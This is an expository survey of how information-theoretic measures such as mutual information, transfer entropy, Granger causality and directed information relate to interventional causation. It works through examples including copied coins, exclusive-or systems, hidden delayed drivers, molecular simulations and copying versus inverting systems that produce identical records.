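# Observational and interventional causal claims in the information-theoretic analysis of dynamical and multi-agent systems

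## Observing a system and intervening on it

Information theory, which began as Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, provides measures of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers now apply these measures to brains, gene networks, cellular automata and groups of interacting agents, and many want to conclude from them that one part of a system influences another. But the data usually come from a system that nobody disturbed, while a claim of influence, as most commonly understood today, concerns what would happen to one part if someone set another to a chosen value. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski et al., 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, calls this interventional sense the most common definition of causation and adds that the intervention need only be possible in principle.

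### A system that changes step by step

A discrete dynamical system can consist of several parts, each in one of a few possible states, that all update together at each time step. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) uses a system made of an OR gate and an AND gate, each of which takes both gates' previous outputs as input. The OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of those outputs was 1, and the AND gate outputs 1 only if both were. With the OR gate's state written first, 00 leads to 00, 10 and 01 both lead to 10, and 11 leads to 11.

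The transition matrix sets this out as a table, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. In the notation of Blondel, Arias and Gavaldà (2016), in *Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks*, the entry in row v and column w is

T(v, w) = P(Vₜ₊₁ = w | Vₜ = v),

where Vₜ is the state of all the parts at time t. For the two gates the matrix has four rows and four columns, and every entry is 0 or 1. In a noisy system the entries lie anywhere between, and each row sums to 1. If the same matrix holds at every step, its α-th power gives the probabilities α steps ahead. Constancy of the matrix does not mean constancy of the state: the planets change position, as Blondel and colleagues remark, while the laws that move them stay the same.

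The observational distribution consists of the probabilities with which states occur together when nobody interferes. It depends on both the matrix and the state in which the system starts. Two gates that start in 10 stay there, so the record is one state repeated. No state leads to 01, so a record can contain it only as the first entry. The matrix still has a row for 01, which describes what the gates would do if someone put them in that state. Mutual information and transfer entropy are both calculated from the observational distribution. Transfer entropy is the number of bits that the past of one part adds to the prediction of a second part's next value, given the second part's own past. Effective information is instead calculated with every present state imposed equally often and so, according to *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), depends only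 on the mechanism.

### Uncertainty and dependence in bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) extends this to n fair tosses, which have n bits, and to a coin that always lands heads, which has 0 bits because its outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81 bits.

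Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y has made:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Two coins tossed separately have a mutual information of 0 bits. A fair coin and a perfect copy of it have a mutual information of 1 bit. If the copy is wrong one time in four, whether the coin landed heads or tails, the mutual information drops to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. Swapping X and Y doesn't change the formula, so mutual information has no direction.

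Conditional mutual information is the same quantity worked out with a third variable already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) ].

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) can be smaller or larger than the mutual information I(X;Y), as *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) points out. Information about X that Y and Z share makes it smaller, while synergy, which is information that several sources give jointly and none gives alone, makes it larger. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) gives a simple example of synergy in which X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, and Z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The coins have no mutual information, but anyone who knows Z and one coin can work out the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

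A partial version of the effect appears in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey by Pearl (2009), the computer scientist whose notation for interventions most of this literature uses. A witness testifies that at least one of two fair coins shows tails. If the witness always testifies when this is true, three equally likely outcomes remain, and each coin now provides about 0.25 bits of information about the other, even though nobody has intervened on either coin and neither affects the other.

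All these quantities are functions of a joint distribution, which makes them associational concepts by Pearl's definition. He calls a concept causal if it cannot be defined from the distribution alone, and his examples include effect, influence and randomisation. In his medical illustration, someone who knew exactly how often every symptom accompanies every disease still could not infer from those frequencies whether curing a symptom would cure the disease. The laws of probability do not determine how a distribution changes when conditions change, so that information has to come from another source.

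### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Pearl's framework uses a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The parents of a node V are the nodes with arrows into V. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that produces its value from the values of its parents and some random input. Pearl stresses that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow asserts that there is no direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be weak.

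The graphs used here contain no loops, so a system with feedback is usually drawn with a separate node for each part at each time step. Blondel and colleagues use the example of two roads between the same cities, where traffic affects today's delay and today's delay affects which road drivers choose tomorrow. Giving today's traffic and tomorrow's traffic separate nodes removes the loop from traffic to delay and back. The OR and AND gates can be drawn the same way, with arrows from both gates at one time step to both gates at the next.

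If the graph has no loops and the random inputs are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. The do-operator acts on this product. The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside. Pearl models the act by deleting the mechanism that normally produces X, putting the constant x in its place, and leaving every other mechanism alone. In a three-variable example from *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026), do(B = 7) turns the mechanism of B into the constant 7 while the other two stay as they were. On the graph, the arrows into B disappear and the arrows out of B remain. In the formula, the factor for the variable that someone has set drops out:

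When an intervention sets X to x, the joint distribution of all the other variables is P(all other variables | do(X = x)) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ denotes the values of Vᵢ's parents, the product includes every Vᵢ except X, and X = x wherever X is a parent.

This is the truncated factorisation. The probabilities it yields form the interventional distribution.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, apply the distinction between observing and intervening to a textbook correlation. Ice cream sales X and violent crime Y both rise with temperature Z, so the observational distribution is P(z) P(x|z) P(y|z). Closing all the ice cream shops removes the middle factor and leaves P(z) P(y|z), so crime still varies with temperature as before. Conditioning on low sales instead selects the days when sales were low, without changing anything in the world. Those days are mostly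 cold, so crime on them is lower.

The assumption that an intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged can fail. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention a patient who is forced to take a drug despite religious objections; being forced may affect the patient's recovery independently of the drug. A modeller who expects such side effects has to include them in the model.

In systems that evolve in time, an intervention may also be brief. The operation do(Xₜ = x) fixes X only at time t, and X follows its ordinary mechanism again from the next step. Blondel and colleagues consider traffic controllers limiting the cars on one road today, and ask how long a journey will take several days later.

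A transition matrix can serve as a table of interventional probabilities only if the model includes every outside factor that matters and those factors are held fixed. Albantakis and colleagues state this condition explicitly. When it is met, the row for state v gives the right probabilities for the next step whether the system reached v by itself or an experimenter put it there. If there is an unrecorded common cause (a variable that influences two others), a row estimated from observations may not hold for imposed states. Albantakis and colleagues propose putting the system into every possible state and seeing what follows, because they note that observation alone is not enough to identify causal relationships in most situations.

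### A coin and its two copies

The smallest system in which observation and intervention disagree has three variables. Z is a fair coin. X copies Z, and Y copies Z. There are arrows from Z to X and from Z to Y, and no arrow between X and Y. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, use this system to introduce interventions, and Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, use it as part of a slightly larger one. The truncated factorisation gives these probabilities:

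| Z, X, Y | Nobody interferes | do(X = 0) | do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the first column of probabilities, X and Y always agree. Each of the two outcomes with nonzero probability contributes ½ log₂ [ ½ / (½ × ½) ] = ½ bit, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit, the maximum for two binary variables. Knowing Z leaves no uncertainty about X or Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

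Setting X to 1 removes the factor P(x|z) and leaves P(z) P(y|z), in which Y is still a copy of a fair coin. Hence P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = ½, although P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. Setting X to 0 also gives ½, so intervening on X does not change the distribution of Y.

An experimenter can also express this result in bits by choosing the intervention at random. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, do so with cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed local rule. They use a fair coin to decide whether to flip one cell, and measure the effect as the mutual information between the coin and a later response. Because the coin is independent of everything else in the system, any dependence between it and the response must come from the intervention. The mutual information is zero exactly when the response has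 the same distribution for both outcomes of the coin. In the copied-coin system, if a new fair coin U sets the value of X, then I(U;Y) = 0 bits. If U sets the value of Z instead, Y follows Z and I(U;Y) = 1 bit.

Tsur and colleagues also measure the difference between observing x and setting it, by averaging log₂ [ P(y|x) / P(y|do(x)) ] over the observed pairs. For the two copies this is log₂ (1 / ½) = 1 bit, which equals their mutual information. Ay and Polani explain more generally that parts of a system may share information because of a common past, without any flow between them.

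An intervention can also have an effect that observation doesn't reveal. When the two gates from the earlier example rest in state 10, the OR gate's output never varies, so its entropy is 0, and so is the mutual information between its present and next outputs. But if someone sets that output to 0 for a single step, the state becomes 00 and stays there. If a fair coin decides whether the output is set to 0 or 1, the OR gate's next output matches the coin every time, and the effect is 1 bit.

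### Two questions about a source and a destination

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish predictive transfer from causal effect. Predictive transfer is how much knowing the state of a source helps to predict the next state of a destination. Causal effect is how much changing the state of the source alters the next state of the destination. Transfer entropy measures predictive transfer. *Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (2026) likewise classes it, along with several related quantities, as a measure of "directed predictability rather than intervention effect".

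Lizier and Prokopenko measured both information transfer and causal effect in a cellular automaton whose background repeats in a short cycle. A background cell is almost completely predictable from its own past, so its neighbour's state adds almost nothing to the prediction, and the measured transfer was close to zero. But the measured causal effect was high, because imposing a different value on the neighbour would have changed the cell. The cycle is also longer than a cell could sustain without its neighbours. Lizier and Prokopenko write that both results are correct, "but from different perspectives."

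A forecaster who can observe X and wants to know Y only needs to ask how well X predicts Y, and in the copied-coin system it does so perfectly. Someone who controls X and wants to change Y needs to ask whether intervening on X affects Y, and in the same system it does not. Both questions are legitimate, but an answer to one should not be reported as an answer to the other. Lizier and Prokopenko found this mistake in the literature of their day, where some authors inferred causality from measures of predictive transfer and others equated the two. Pearl holds that even exact knowledge of the observational distribution is not enough to establish causation, because every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. An author who draws a causal conclusion from observational data therefore has to state that assumption.

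## What transfer entropy measures, and what a positive value can come from

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced transfer entropy as a directed alternative to mutual information, which takes no account of how a system changes over time. The measure spread quickly. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) reports an average of 100 citations a year to Schreiber's paper alone, and argues that many users of transfer entropy misinterpret its value.

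### Schreiber's definition

Let X and Y be two series of states that someone has recorded side by side. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) ].

Here yₜ₊₁ is the next value of Y, yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the last k values of Y up to time t, and xₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the last l values of X. The denominator is the probability of the next value given only Y's history, and the numerator is its probability given X's history as well. Their log ratio is positive where X's history makes the actual next value more probable and negative where it makes it less probable. The factor in front weights each combination of values by how often it occurs in the record. The resulting average is never negative, and it is zero only if adding X's history never changes the next value's probability.

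Schreiber arrives at the formula through coding. Suppose someone designs the shortest possible code for Y's next value on the assumption that X's history is irrelevant. Transfer entropy is the number of extra bits per step that this assumption costs when it is wrong. It is also a conditional mutual information, I(Yₜ₊₁; Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾), and therefore a difference between two uncertainties:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾).

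If X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y copies the previous toss with an error one time in four, Y's own past doesn't help predict its next value. The transfer entropy from X to Y is then 0.19 bits, which is the mutual information between a toss and its copy. The transfer entropy from Y to X is 0 because each new toss is independent of everything before it.

Earlier authors had tried to give mutual information a direction by delaying one of the series and calculating I(Xₜ₋τ; Yₜ) for some lag τ. Schreiber calls this an important but somewhat arbitrary improvement, because it doesn't separate information that two parts exchange from information they share through a common history or a common input. He tested mutual information and transfer entropy on a row of 100 sites in which each site's next value depends on its own value and that of one neighbour, so that influence can travel in only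 one direction. At a certain coupling strength, the row settles into a pattern that repeats every two steps. The mutual information between neighbours is then 1 bit, but the transfer entropy is 0 because a site's own last value already determines its next one. The influence is still there, as it was in the repeating background of Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton. The transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every strength he tried.

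Delayed mutual information can also miss an influence. In another of Schreiber's lattices, with each site's value reduced to 0 or 1, the neighbour's effect depends on the site's own state. Delayed mutual information ignores that state, so the effects in the two states cancel and it is zero. Transfer entropy takes the state into account, and it is positive and grows with the square of the coupling strength.

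### How much history to include

Schreiber regards l = 1 and l = k as the natural choices for the length l of the source's history, and notes that l = 1 is usually easier to compute. The length k of the target's history matters more. Suppose that Y repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 and X copies Y's previous value, but X has no effect on Y. With k = 1, Y's present value doesn't determine its next one, because either value can be followed by 0 or 1. Adding X's present value, which is Y's previous value, does determine it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. That bit comes from Y's own past, which X has copied. With k = 2, Y's history already includes both values needed to predict the next one, so the transfer entropy is 0.

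Lizier and Prokopenko therefore recommend making k as large as possible when the aim is to measure predictive transfer. The amount of data limits how large k can be. With binary states, l = 1 and k = 16, one has to estimate the frequencies of 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) combinations of values.

A longer history can also lower the transfer entropy when the mechanism stays the same. In one of their cellular automata, Lizier and Prokopenko measured the transfer entropy from a cell to its neighbour while also conditioning on the target's other neighbour. It was 0.521 bits with k = 1 and 0.193 bits with k = 16. The automaton's rule was the same in both calculations, but sixteen past values of the target are enough to predict much of what the neighbours would otherwise have added. Lizier and Prokopenko advise anyone who wants to approximate causal effect to include exactly those past states of the target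 that help to produce its next state. Following this advice requires already knowing a good deal about the mechanism. In the repeating sequence above, it means using k = 2, since each value of Y is the opposite of the value two steps before.

### Granger causality, directed information and conditional versions

Transfer entropy has an older relative in econometrics. Clive Granger, building on an idea of Norbert Wiener's, proposed that X causes Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what the other available information allows. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, calls the name misleading, since the definition neither requires nor directly implies that X is a cause in the interventional sense. The usual measure compares the variance of the prediction errors without X and with X:

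F(X→Y) = ln [ variance without X's past / variance with X's past ].

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that F is exactly twice the transfer entropy when all the variables are jointly Gaussian and both measures use natural logarithms. This is because the entropy of a Gaussian variable is a constant plus half the logarithm of its variance. Subtracting one conditional entropy from another cancels the constants and leaves half the logarithm of the variance ratio. For example, if X's past halves the error variance, the transfer entropy is half a bit.

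Transfer entropy and Granger causality can differ outside the Gaussian case. A nonzero Granger causality still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy also picks up nonlinear dependence that a linear regression misses. Transfer entropy is harder to estimate, and Barnett and colleagues knew of no general result for testing its significance, whereas Granger causality had one. They see no difference between the two measures on the question of causation, and write that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a causal factor left out of the analysis cannot appear in its result.

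Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990 for communication channels with feedback, covers a whole sequence of n steps:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

Directed information differs from transfer entropy in including Xᵢ, the value of X at the same moment as Yᵢ. Tsur and colleagues show that each of its terms is the transfer entropy with full history plus an instantaneous part, the information that Xᵢ and Yᵢ share once both pasts are known. The instantaneous part is the same in both directions. For example, if X and Y both receive the same fresh coin toss at every step, the transfer entropy is 0 both ways, while the directed information over n steps is n bits both ways.

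Conditional transfer entropy adds the past of a third series Z to what the forecaster already knows:

T(X→Y|Z) = I(Yₜ₊₁; past of X | past of Y, past of Z).

*Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) distinguishes an apparent transfer entropy, which leaves out all other sources, from a complete one, which conditions on every other source of the target. Sun and Bollt introduced the conditional measure under the name causation entropy to separate direct from indirect influence. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, X's past may help predict Y, but it adds nothing once Z's past is known.

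### A hidden driver with two delays

Suppose a hidden source produces a new fair bit Zₜ at every step. X takes the value of that bit one step later and Y two steps later, so Xₜ₊₁ = Zₜ and Yₜ₊₂ = Zₜ. Neither X nor Y affects the other. But in the record, Yₜ₊₁ always equals Xₜ, because both equal Zₜ₋₁. The table shows one such run, and then the same run with X set to 1 at time 4.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
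|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z (hidden) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X with do(X₄ = 1) | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y with do(X₄ = 1) | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Y's past consists of earlier coin tosses, so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Y's next value. X's last value removes that uncertainty, so T(X→Y) = 1 bit, the maximum for a binary target. T(Y→X) is 0 because X's next value is a bit that has not yet reached Y. Both values would be the same if Y copied X. But setting X does not change Y: P(Yₜ₊₁ = 1 | Xₜ = 1) is 1, while P(Yₜ₊₁ = 1 | do(Xₜ = 1)) is ½, and the last row of the table is the same as the row for the undisturbed Y.

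Tsur and colleagues use the same record, with the letters swapped, as an example of directed information that runs only one way, which they describe as a one-way causal flow. But the hidden bits produce that record without any causal flow between the two series.

If someone measures Z, conditioning on it reduces the transfer entropy from X to Y to 0, provided that the conditioning includes Zₜ₋₁. Y's next value is Zₜ₋₁, so X adds no information once Zₜ₋₁ is known. Schreiber suggested conditioning on the present value of a known common driver, which here is Zₜ. Zₜ is a fresh bit that has reached neither X nor Y, so conditioning on it alone would leave the full bit of transfer entropy. A conditional value of 0 does not by itself prove that X has no effect on Y. X is an exact copy of Z, so the value would be 0 even if Y copied X.

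This example depends on the difference in delay. Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, found in simulations that common inputs create a false directed link when they reach one series later than the other, but not when they reach both at once. His inputs, however, have no memory from one step to the next. A hidden source with memory can produce a false link even with equal delays. In Elvira's running example, unrecorded breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure. The past of either signal reflects the breathing only imperfectly, and adding the other signal's past gives a better estimate of it, so each signal can help to predict the other although neither affects the other. In recordings from a patient with sleep apnoea, Schreiber found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breath rate than the other way round, and added that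 both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

In branching networks, a common driver often reaches two nodes at different times. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives transfer entropies for Gaussian processes on directed trees, where signals spread from a root, and finds many positive values between nodes that have no link. The signal from a shared ancestor reaches a node one step before it reaches nodes one level further down another branch. Appropriate conditioning removes these false links, but in a tree every ancestor can be measured.

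When the driver cannot be measured, some authors try to detect it from the two series alone. Arai allows the random input to the target to correlate with the earlier random input to the source, then tests whether the source's last value still matters. This removed the false links in his simulations, but it relies on the assumptions that any real effect comes from the source's last value alone and that the target has no effect on the source. If the source has no memory, as in the hidden-bit example, its last value and its last random input are the same number, so the method cannot distinguish a real effect from a shared input.

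Another proposed test is to reverse the record in time and check whether the apparent direction of influence also reverses. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) finds that passing this test does not rule out a hidden common cause. The hidden-bit record would pass, since in reversed time X copies Y's last value.

A positive value can arise even without a third variable. Suppose Y affects X, Y changes slowly, and the instrument recording Y is noisy. X's past then carries information about the true state of Y that Y's recorded history lacks. This information helps predict the next reading of Y, so transfer entropy from X to Y is positive even though the only real influence runs from Y to X. Elvira lists measurement noise, filtering and infrequent sampling among the common sources of error in Granger analysis.

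A misleading link can still reflect a real effect. Elvira contrasts the hidden breathing with a chain of five variables in which each affects the next and the third is unrecorded. Analysing the other four gives a direct link from the second to the fourth. Setting the second to a new value would change the fourth, so the only mistake is calling the link direct. With only the two recorded series, a positive value looks much the same in both situations, but an engineer who acted on it would succeed only in the chain.

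### When two sources act only together

James and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if no variables are hidden. They question whether the bits that transfer entropy measures can be attributed to the source alone. Both their examples use exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

In the example with two series, X is a fair coin toss at every step, Y starts from a fair coin toss, and then

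Yₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Yₜ.

Y's past alone gives no information about its next value, because the new toss is as likely to flip Y as to leave it unchanged. Once Y's past is known, X's last value determines the next Y completely, so T(X→Y) = 1 bit. This does not show that X sends Y one bit per step, because the same calculation works with the two pasts swapped. X's past alone gives no information about Y's next value either, and once X's past is known, Y's past supplies the whole bit: I(Yₜ₊₁; past of Y | past of X) = 1. Y's next value has only 1 bit of entropy, so X and Y cannot each have supplied one, and the single bit comes from the two pasts jointly.

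Unlike in the hidden-driver example, X does influence Y here. Someone who can see Yₜ and set Xₜ controls Yₜ₊₁ completely, although setting Xₜ without knowing Yₜ leaves Yₜ₊₁ as evenly balanced as before. James and colleagues dispute the description of the bit as something that travelled from X to Y.

In the example with three series, X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and a third series W combines them:

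Wₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Yₜ.

T(X→W) = 0 and T(Y→W) = 0, since neither source alone changes the odds for W, and W's past doesn't help. Yet the two sources together determine W exactly. Conditional transfer entropy detects this, with T(X→W|Y) = 1 bit and T(Y→W|X) = 1 bit, but these add up to 2 bits for a target that has only 1. A network diagram with an arrow for every positive pairwise transfer entropy would show three unconnected points, and one based on the conditional version would show two separate arrows of 1 bit each. James and colleagues suggest hypergraphs instead, in which a single link can join more than two nodes.

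Lizier and Prokopenko avoid the double counting by adding sources one at a time, each conditioned on those before it. For W, this assigns 0 bits to the first source and 1 bit to the second. The total is right, but how it is divided between the sources depends on the order the analyst chose.

Schreiber's lattice in which the delayed mutual information vanished has a weaker form of the same structure. A site is slightly more likely to become 0 if it and its neighbour match, and 1 if they differ. Schreiber used this lattice to show the advantage of transfer entropy, but by the argument of James and colleagues, the measured bits come from the states of the two sites jointly.

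### Why conditioning can add dependence

Conditioning on Z can raise the information that X and Y share as well as lower it. In both exclusive-or examples, it raises that information from 0 to 1 bit. James and colleagues trace most misreadings of transfer entropy to the mistaken idea that I(X;Y|Z) is what X and Y share after removing the influence of Z.

They explain the increase with the partial information decomposition, which splits what two inputs reveal about an output into four parts:

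I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is the redundant information, which either input provides. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each input, and S is the synergy, which the inputs provide only together. X₁ alone provides R + U₁. Conditioning on X₂ removes R and adds S, which gives U₁ + S. Transfer entropy from X to Y conditions on Y's past, so it is the sum of the information unique to X's past and the synergy between the two pasts.

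In the hidden-driver example, X's last value and the earlier bit of Z are copies of each other, so all the information they give about Y is redundant, and conditioning on Z removes it. In the exclusive-or examples, all the information is synergistic, and conditioning creates the bit of information. James and colleagues think the unique information might properly measure what one series sends another, but there was no generally accepted way to calculate it when they wrote.

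The added dependence can also suggest an effect that does not exist. Let X and U be independent series of fair bits, with U unrecorded, and let Zₜ₊₁ = Xₜ ⊕ Uₜ and Yₜ₊₂ = Uₜ. X has no effect on Y, and T(X→Y) is correctly 0. But Zₜ₊₁ and Xₜ together determine Uₜ, and therefore Yₜ₊₂, so T(X→Y|Z) is 1 bit if the history of X goes back two steps. Conditioning on one more variable removed a false bit in the hidden-driver example, but here it produces one. Which happens depends on the arrows of the causal graph, so the analyst has to know something about them before choosing what to condition on.

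### Molecules at equilibrium

Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*, compared transfer entropy directly with interventions in systems that obey detailed balance. In these systems, transitions between any two states are equally frequent in both directions, so the statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time. Delayed correlations between two variables are therefore symmetric, and any measured asymmetry comes from sampling or simulation error. Transfer entropy can still differ between the two directions because it involves three quantities, the present of both variables and the future of one.

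They simulated one molecule of the amino acid tryptophan in a box with 960 water molecules, and calculated the transfer entropy at a range of lags τ as I(X₀; Y_τ | Y₀). The transfer entropy was almost entirely in one direction between two of the angles that describe the molecule's shape, and also between two energies that change when the molecule absorbs light. The source in the second pair was the energy that stayed correlated with its own past for longer, about 7 picoseconds compared with about 1 picosecond for the other.

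To find out where such asymmetries come from, Del Tatto and colleagues built much simpler models, including one with three states, A, B and C. X has a different value in each state, while Y is 0 in both A and B and 1 in C. The system moves to C with probability 0.5 from one of the two states where Y is 0, and with probability 0.1 from the other. Knowing X therefore improves a forecast of Y, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is about 0.07 nats (0.10 bits). The transfer entropy from Y to X is exactly 0, because Y adds no information once X is known.

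Their other models use Langevin dynamics, in which random forces push a point around a landscape of valleys and barriers. The transfer entropy runs from X to Y if X distinguishes more valleys than Y does. It also runs from X to Y on a symmetric landscape if X moves more slowly, because the present value of a slow variable remains informative for longer. The asymmetry in transfer entropy disappears there when both variables have equal friction. A one-way transfer entropy can therefore reflect how finely a variable describes the state of the system, or how long its value remains informative about that state.

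They ran the interventions on two Langevin systems with a third variable, Z, which they left out of the transfer entropy calculation. Both systems have the same landscape in X and Y. In each, they set X at time 0 to one of two distant values, left the other variables as they were, let the system run freely, and measured how far apart the resulting distributions of Y were at each later lag. They then repeated the procedure, setting Y and measuring the distributions of X.

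In one system, Z behaves the same way in every valley. Setting X changed Y even at long lags, but setting Y had no effect on X once the system had time to settle within a valley. Consistent with these results, the transfer entropy was large from X to Y and small from Y to X.

In the other system, Z separates two valleys that are indistinguishable along X, and the barrier between them is higher than any visible in X and Y. The transfer entropy between X and Y had the same one-way form as before. Setting X changed Y, but the change died out at much shorter lags than the transfer entropy suggested. Setting Z changed both X and Y for a long time. At long lags, then, X predicts Y because both depend on which side of the hidden barrier the system is on. An analyst who took the transfer entropy for a causal effect would correctly conclude that X affects Y but overestimate how long the effect lasts.

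When Del Tatto and colleagues conditioned on Z, the misleading long-lasting transfer entropy from X to Y disappeared. They give an exact version of this by adding a fourth state to the three-state model. X and Y produce the same record as before, with the same transfer entropy of 0.10 bits, but conditioning on a variable Z that distinguishes all four states reduces it to 0. As with the hidden bits, X is a function of Z in this model, so the conditional transfer entropy would be 0 whatever effect X had on Y. The interventions in the Langevin systems are better evidence about that effect because they changed X while leaving Z alone.

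In AIP's *Untangling cause and correlation in molecular simulations* (2025), a news article about the published version of the study, co-author Alessandro Laio says the work shows how to measure causality in equilibrium systems. The interventions support his claim for the models, but Del Tatto and colleagues did not intervene on the tryptophan molecule, and they treat its one-way transfer entropies as candidate causal links. The molecule's angles share some atoms, which rigid constraints hold in place, so it may be impossible to set one angle to a chosen value without moving another at the same instant.

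## Why the same record can come from different causes, and which assumptions help

Transfer entropy, Granger causality and directed information are all functions of the observational distribution. Two systems with the same observational distribution therefore have the same value of each, even if their mechanisms differ and they respond differently to an intervention. An analyst cannot use these measures, or any other quantity calculated from that distribution, to tell which system produced a record. A longer record doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of a distribution that both systems share.

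### Copying and inverting

Ay and Polani use two systems to show that the same record can come from different causes. Each system has two parts, X and Y, and starts in state 01 or 10 with equal probability, where the first digit is X's state. In the copying system, each part takes the other's previous value. In the inverting system, each part flips its own previous value and ignores the other. From 01, the copying system moves to 10 because the two values swap places, and the inverting system moves to 10 because both values flip. Both systems then return to 01 and keep alternating between the two states.

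| Present state | Next state, copying | Next state, inverting |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 01 |
| 00 | 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 |

A record contains only the states 01 and 10, and the two columns agree for both, so the two systems produce identical records. Each variable's last value already determines its next one, so the other variable's past adds no information, and the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions in both systems.

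Now suppose the state is 01 and someone sets X to 1, making it 11. Without the intervention, Y would have been 0 at the next step in both systems. With it, Y is still 0 in the inverting system but becomes 1 in the copying system, because there Y takes the value imposed on X. X therefore has complete control over Y's next value in the copying system and no effect on it in the inverting system. Ay and Polani's own measure, information flow, uses imposed values and is 1 bit for copying and 0 for inverting.

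Sixteen deterministic systems could produce this record, because the rows for 00 and 11 could each lead to any of the four states. Nobody could tell these systems apart by watching, but an experimenter who knew that the system was deterministic could identify it by imposing 00 once and 11 once.

### A rival for every model

The problem also arises in systems that do not repeat themselves. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows that every causal model has an alternative with the same observational distribution but different responses to intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on one another, the alternative has a single hidden variable that generates them all, and no observed variable affects another. If they are independent, the alternative contains an influence that does not change the observational distribution.

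The same work gives an example of the second, less familiar kind of rival. Two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, determine whether a patient receives a treatment (X) and whether the patient recovers (Y). In one model, X copies U₁ and Y copies U₂, so the treatment has no effect. In the rival, patients receive the treatment when the coins match. They recover if U₁ is 1, and also if U₁ is 0, U₂ is 1 and they receive the treatment. Without intervention, patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 are never treated, because their coins don't match. In both models, all four combinations of X and Y therefore have probability ¼, and the mutual information between X and Y is 0. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate in the rival from ½ to ¾.

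In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) state as a general proposition that the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones without added assumptions. The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems with n variables in which a description of constant length answers every observational question, but the answers to interventional questions take a number of bits that grows with n².

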